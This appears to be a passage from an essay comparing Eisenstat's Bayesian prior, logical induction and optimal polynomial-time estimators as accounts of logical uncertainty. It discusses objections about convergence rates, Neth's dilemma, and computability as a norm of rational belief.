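Eisenstat's agent has more coherent beliefs at any given time than a logical inductor. Its probabilities obey propositional logic exactly from the first day, while a logical inductor's early prices can give "φ and ψ" a higher probability than ψ. The agent's current probability for φ is also the average of the probabilities it would have after each possible next announcement, weighted by how likely it thinks each announcement is, so it never expects its probability to rise or fall on average.

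Its timely beliefs are much worse. Suppose the weights are balanced, so that swapping an atom with its negation everywhere does not change the process. Then an atom that appears in no announcement has probability exactly 1/2. Take a sequence of atoms φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that are all theorems, and a source whose announcements do not contain φₙ until day 2ⁿ. For every n, the agent gives φₙ a probability of 1/2 on day n. A logical inductor's probability for φₙ on day n goes to 1 if a program can print the sequence quickly.

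The Benford test gives a similar result. Suppose the agent learns that exactly one of the nine possible first digits of 3 ↑³ 3 is right. If the weights are symmetrical across the nine digits, the agent gives a leading 1 a probability of 1/9, or about 0.111, instead of 0.301. Data about other powers of 3 make no difference unless some announcement links them to 3 ↑³ 3. Less symmetrical weights would give different probabilities, but nobody has proved that any choice of weights makes the agent learn such frequencies. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a cartoon version of the result, still considered logical induction "the gold standard".

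Perfect propositional logic also takes a lot of computation. A truth table for 300 atoms has 2³⁰⁰ rows. Eisenstat's agent can never be unsure whether a formula is a tautology, but people often are when the formula is large. Pettigrew's example of innocent ignorance is a first-year student who has not yet worked through the truth table for Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p".

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* proposes a successor that learns which logical rules to rely on. It replaces the fixed check for contradictions with randomly drawn programs, each of which accepts or rejects a list of statements within a time limit. A program stays in use as long as it meets the time limit, accepts everything the source has announced, and never rejects both φ and "not φ" as the next entry. When the remaining programs differ on the next statement, the total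 weight on each side sets the odds. Programs that follow the rules behind the true theorems keep their weight, and those that conflict with them drop out one by one.

Such an agent could come to trust a machine that prints truths faster than anyone can prove them, without having to give positive probability to the machine's whole infinite output. Giving it positive probability would make the prior impossible to compute to within a known error by a known time, since the machine might print φ at any later point. But the post presents its main claims as plausible guesses, without proofs, and its author soon found a problem. Some useful rules can end up forbidding both φ and "not φ", and the agent then becomes nearly certain that a rule that has always held will eventually fail.

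### Mercier and colleagues' request

Mercier and colleagues end their paper by asking for a computable probability function that "learns *logically*". It should reflect how statements bear on one another, but it need not assign probability 1 to every theorem. They suggest requiring only that B have probability 1 given A and "A implies B". They also suggest looking at distributions over "impossible worlds", sets of statements that may be inconsistent.

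Eisenstat's prior fits this description closely. It is computable, and it meets their condition because truth tables rule out any list that contains A, "A implies B" and "not B". Its lists are also impossible worlds of a sort, since a list may contain several axioms of PA and the negation of a theorem that follows from them, as long as showing the contradiction requires more than propositional logic.

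However, the condition they suggest is too weak. It is nearly the same as Garber's rule (K), and every propositionally coherent prior satisfies it, including the fair-coin prior, whose probabilities a troll can manipulate forever. A better requirement would be that probabilities converge regardless of the order of the proofs, which Eisenstat's prior also meets.

It is less useful for the purpose behind the request, an inductive logic for scientific hypotheses. The agent treats "all ravens are black" as an atom with no connection to any particular raven until the source announces one. Even after the source announces that the claim implies each of its instances, the limit is Demski's distribution, under which confidence in a universal claim need not approach 1 as the instances come in. *Further Progress* also leaves open how to combine the design with sequence prediction. The agent is nearly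 sure to hear φ or its negation within a known time, which fits badly with predictions about things that nobody will observe for a long time.

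## Whether a limit with no known rate is any use to a finite agent

Mercier and colleagues construct coherent, approximable probabilities for arithmetic and then argue that these are useless to us. They start from the fact that we don't know at any stage of the computation how close the current guess is to its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low.

Scientists rely on large-sample results all the time, so Mercier and colleagues think it too quick to dismiss every long-run guarantee with Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. But those results usually come with a rate of convergence. If we toss a coin of unknown bias 10,000 times, the frequency of heads will be within 0.02 of the bias with a probability above 99.9%, whatever the bias is. Mercier and colleagues argue that sensible scientists need a reasonable rate before they trust a method that is correct only in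 the limit, and that nobody can give one for an approximable prior. They conclude that for finite beings, such a prior is as useless as one that can't be defined in arithmetic. Their paper does not discuss logical induction.

Rates of convergence are known for coin tosses, but not for Bayesian learning in general. A theorem of Paul Lévy implies that a Bayesian agent's estimates of a quantity converge to the true value with probability 1 as evidence comes in. Philosophers treat this result as central to Bayesian epistemology, although the classical theorem gives no rate. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, define a rate as a function that takes an error ε and returns a stage after which every estimate is within ε of the limit. They identify cases in which a program can compute such a function,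 and know of no earlier results of this kind. Many people have therefore relied on a limit without a known rate, though perhaps they should not have.

Lopez-Wild, who co-wrote the objection with two others, requires for a related reason that a machine computing a real number never erase its output. If it could, we would never know anything about the final result with certainty, which he thinks would make the computation useless. But certainty is a high standard, and if a program has revised only three of its last thousand answers, we have some reason to rely on the next one, much as we rely on a thermometer that has usually been right.

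An agent that has to act must stop the computation at some point. Sterkenburg describes the resulting dilemma for Solomonoff induction, whose predictions are also approximable only in the limit. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which loses the universal guarantee. If no program could make that decision, the agent has no effective method for obtaining the predictions.

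In logic, we can say how badly a stopping rule can fail. Let b be a program that takes any statement φ and returns the stage at which to stop. The guess at stage b(φ) is then a computable estimate, and by the earlier argument using the program R, any such estimate is off by at least 1/2 for some statement. This is true even if b allows 10¹⁰⁰ stages for every symbol in φ. But we build that statement, "R outputs 1", from b in order to defeat b. We can't infer from it how often a sensible stopping rule would fail on the statements people care about.

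### Any finite number of ruined days

By the theorem behind the earlier example of the 23rd day, a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. So although the logical induction criterion also constrains beliefs before the limit, it doesn't guarantee that the prices on any particular day are reasonable.

If no trader can exploit market A, then none can exploit a market B that has the same prices as A after day N. Suppose some trader does exploit B, with unlimited possible gains and bounded possible losses. A second trader can then exploit A by doing nothing through day N and copying the first trader's purchases and sales after that. If the first trader's strategy depends on earlier prices, the second uses B's prices for the first N days, which we can write into its program as a finite table. The two traders' holdings differ only by the tickets that the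 first one bought or sold by day N, which are worth at most some fixed sum, so the second trader's possible gains are also unlimited and its possible losses bounded.

We could replace the first 10¹⁰⁰ days of a logical inductor's prices with random numbers and still have a logical inductor. A finite record of prices therefore can't show whether a market satisfies the logical induction criterion. An agent that wants to know whether to trust today's price has to study the algorithm that produced it. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, the 1,000th trader on the list has a weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it may take a very long time to correct a price, even if its strategy is excellent.

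### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction complain that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine and that no program can compute them. Its defenders reply that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate them. As Sterkenburg reports, Sven Neth argued in 2023 that the defenders cannot rely on both replies, because two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

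This follows from a diagonal argument of Putnam's. Let p be any computable probability distribution over endless sequences of bits. A program can generate a sequence D by choosing, at each step, a bit that p gives a probability below 0.51. The probability of the first n bits of D under p is then less than 0.51ⁿ, which goes to 0, and p's predictions on D never converge to the truth. Another computable distribution q may give D a positive probability, and q's predictions on D then do converge to the truth.

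For example, let p treat every bit as a fair coin toss, and let D consist entirely of 0s. Let q give probability 1/2 to fair coin tosses and 1/2 to an endless run of 0s. After ten 0s, q gives another 0 a probability of about 0.9995. Under p, the probability stays at 1/2 however many 0s appear.

In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) study conditions that guarantee eventual agreement. The best-known result, a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, implies that if two forecasters give probability 0 to exactly the same events, each is certain that their forecasts will converge. Here p and q do not meet this condition, since p gives an endless run of 0s probability 0 and q gives it 1/2.

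Neth's argument applies only in part to logic. For undecidable statements, logical inductors have no guarantee of long-run agreement that could be lost, since two of them can disagree about the consistency of PA even in their limits. For decidable statements, all inductors have the same limits, and they also come to agree about the nth theorem by day n in any sequence of theorems that a program can generate quickly. These guarantees apply to the computable market itself, so we don't need to approximate it by something that might lack them.

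Putnam's argument still applies to the market because the market is computable. Let χₙ be a statement that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 1/2". A program can calculate that price, so PA proves or refutes χₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the day-n price of χₙ converges to 1/2. If the price were often clearly below 1/2, a trader could profit by buying on those days, since χₙ would be true, and if it were often clearly above 1/2, a trader could profit by selling.

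The price of χₙ on day n therefore never becomes a reliable guide to whether χₙ is true, although a program could find out by running the market for n days and checking that price. The criterion allows this because the calculation takes too long for polynomial-time traders. Logical induction can be computable because it doesn't require prices to reflect every computable pattern. But this also means that a second inductor that runs for longer each day may already price χₙ close to its truth value on day n, while the first still prices it at about 1/2.

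### What the replies achieve

A defender of logical induction can answer Mercier and colleagues that an agent rarely needs the limit for a single statement. It needs good guesses about a succession of different questions, and logical induction guarantees something about the probability it assigns to the nth question on day n. If a single program can quickly print each theorem in an infinite sequence, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n falls below 0.99 only finitely many times.

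However, the agent cannot calculate when the last bad guess will come. Suppose a program B could take any quickly computable sequence of statements and return a day after which the prices on the diagonal are above 3/4 if all the statements are theorems, and below 1/4 if all are refutable. We could give B the sequence that repeats a single statement φ, run the market past that day, and read the price of φ. This procedure would always stop and would tell theorems from refutable statements. But a program R could apply the procedure to "R outputs 1", then output 0 if the result is "theorem" and 1 if it is "refutable". The procedure would be wrong about that statement, so B cannot exist.

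Another reply is that no coherent assignment over PA has a computable rate, so anyone who insists on one must give up coherence, even as a limit. Eisenstat's prior is computable, as Mercier and colleagues request, but it has the same problem. If the source announces exactly the theorems of PA, the agent's probabilities converge to a coherent limit, but no program can bound the remaining distance for every statement. So if we want the limit, the missing rate is no reason to prefer Eisenstat's prior to an approximable one. This reply shows that the objection applies very widely, but not that a limit without a rate is useful.

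Mercier and colleagues go too far in equating approximable priors with undefinable ones. We can already run a program that approximates a coherent assignment, and improve its guesses by running it for longer, whereas no program's guesses converge to an assignment that meets the Gaifman condition.

This advantage is limited to statements that PA does not decide. Every coherent assignment, including the undefinable one, gives the same values to the statements PA does decide, and a search for proofs will eventually find those values. For undecidable statements, approximability ensures that the guesses converge, though the values they converge to depend partly on arbitrary choices. Convergence is still useful to an agent that may later adopt one of these statements as an axiom, because the agent will need conditional probabilities that do not keep changing.

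Sterkenburg also argues that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction tells us almost nothing about which prediction method to use, because any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose a suitable universal machine and limits on the computation. The same is true in logic, where any finite list of guesses can be the start of a sequence that converges to any approximable assignment. To choose between two programs that we can run for only a year, we need to know something about their guesses during that year.

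### Average error compared with efficient rivals

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose a guarantee of another kind with their optimal polynomial-time estimators. They consider a class of questions x with numerical answers f(x), such as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. An estimator P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

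where the allowance ε(k) may depend on Q but shrinks as k grows. The estimator answers each question once, and the definition does not require its answers to converge on anything for a single question.

It does require the answers to match frequencies. Suppose a fast program picks out a class containing a fraction a of the questions, and P's estimates for the class are too low by at least d on average. A rival could add d to P's estimates for that class and leave the rest alone, which would lower the average squared error by at least a·d². So a·d² can be at most ε(k). If ε(k) is 0.0001 and the class contains 1% of the questions, d is at most 0.1. The Benford test has a similar requirement, but the inequality also limits the size of the bias for a given ε(k).

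In some cases, we can get a bound that applies immediately. Suppose we can generate questions together with their answers, for instance by multiplying two large primes and asking whether the smaller one ends in a 3. We test 2,000 fast programs on 100,000 such questions and keep the one with the lowest average squared error. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be at least 99% sure that its average squared error on new questions from the same source is less than 0.02 above that of the best program on the list. Mercier and colleagues admire this sort of guarantee in statistics.

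The program R doesn't invalidate this bound, because a single statement hardly affects an average. For the same reason, the bound doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular statement. With an allowance of 0.0001, an estimator may be completely wrong about a class that contains one question in a million. The bound also depends on a distribution that someone has to choose, and it applies only if future questions come from it. We can't generate undecidable statements with their answers in this way, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the estimates are coherent.

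### Computability as a norm of belief

No program can have coherent beliefs over PA at any given time, so either rationality does not require computable agents to be coherent, or it requires something they cannot do.

Belot (2023), in *That Does Not Compute*, describes a similar choice about chance. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, our confidence in an event should roughly match what we take its chance to be. On one attractive version of Lewis's account of chance, only non-computable priors satisfy the principle. Defenders of Lewis must find a better version of the account, weaken the principle, or accept that rationality requires tasks no Turing machine can perform.

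Lopez-Wild rejects the last option because he thinks that "ought" implies "can". He is responding to a dispute between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad about whether epistemology should make allowances for our limitations. Carr objects that theories that make such allowances excuse a limited memory but not a tendency towards delusional reasoning, and that only convention separates the two. Thorstad replies that the limits that matter are those of an agent's fixed cognitive architecture, such as the capacity of its working memory. On this view, what is rational varies from one agent to another.

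Lopez-Wild proposes to excuse agents only from what no Turing machine can do. The same standard then applies to a person, a computer and a dog. It is very lenient about what counts as possible because it ignores limits on time and memory, so running the Benford algorithm's 10¹²⁰ simulations for a 100-bit statement would count as something an agent can do. He adds that if no computable agent can do something, such agents are not obliged to do it, but it doesn't follow that they are obliged to avoid it.

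Lopez-Wild uses the standard to settle an old dispute about countable additivity, the addition rule for infinitely many exclusive events. De Finetti rejected the rule because it excludes a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win. He argues that no program can compute the probabilities in such a lottery. Suppose a program reads an endless list of facts about a set of numbers. After reading that the set contains 1 through m, it has to output an estimate of the set's probability. The right answer is 1 if the set contains all the numbers, but 0 if it contains only the first m.

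This argument depends on how the program receives the set. A finite text can describe any set that is finite or leaves out only finitely many numbers, such as "only 3 and 8" or "everything except 3 and 8". A program that gives 0 to descriptions of the first kind and 1 to those of the second computes the lottery's probabilities for all these sets. Lopez-Wild's claim that a computable agent's coherent beliefs have to be countably additive is therefore too general. The difference matters in logic, where an agent can read a whole statement before assigning it a probability.

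If "ought" implies "can", Bayesian updating also cannot be required in every case. Roy (2011), in *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming*, proves that some computable distributions have conditional distributions that no program can compute. He also shows that conditioning becomes possible with additional structure, such as noise in the observations. Lopez-Wild leaves open what should replace conditioning where it fails.

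Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, also argue that computable probabilities are a suitable model of more realistic Bayesian reasoners. According to the paper, the sequences of observations that guarantee such agents' convergence to the truth are exactly the algorithmically random ones. These sequences are typical of what the agent's prior leads it to expect, in a sense that algorithms can specify. The paper uses this result to answer sceptics about the philosophical importance of convergence theorems. Their 2024 paper calls computability a natural constraint on a Bayesian agent but sets aside what gives it a special status.

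By Lopez-Wild's standard, the criterion of logical induction could be a norm for computable agents, since a program can satisfy it. But the criterion applies only to an infinite sequence of days, so by the theorem about ruined days, an agent that exists for only 10,000 days can set any prices on those days without violating it. A norm that such an agent could violate would have to restrict its guesses within those 10,000 days, as a bound on average error does.
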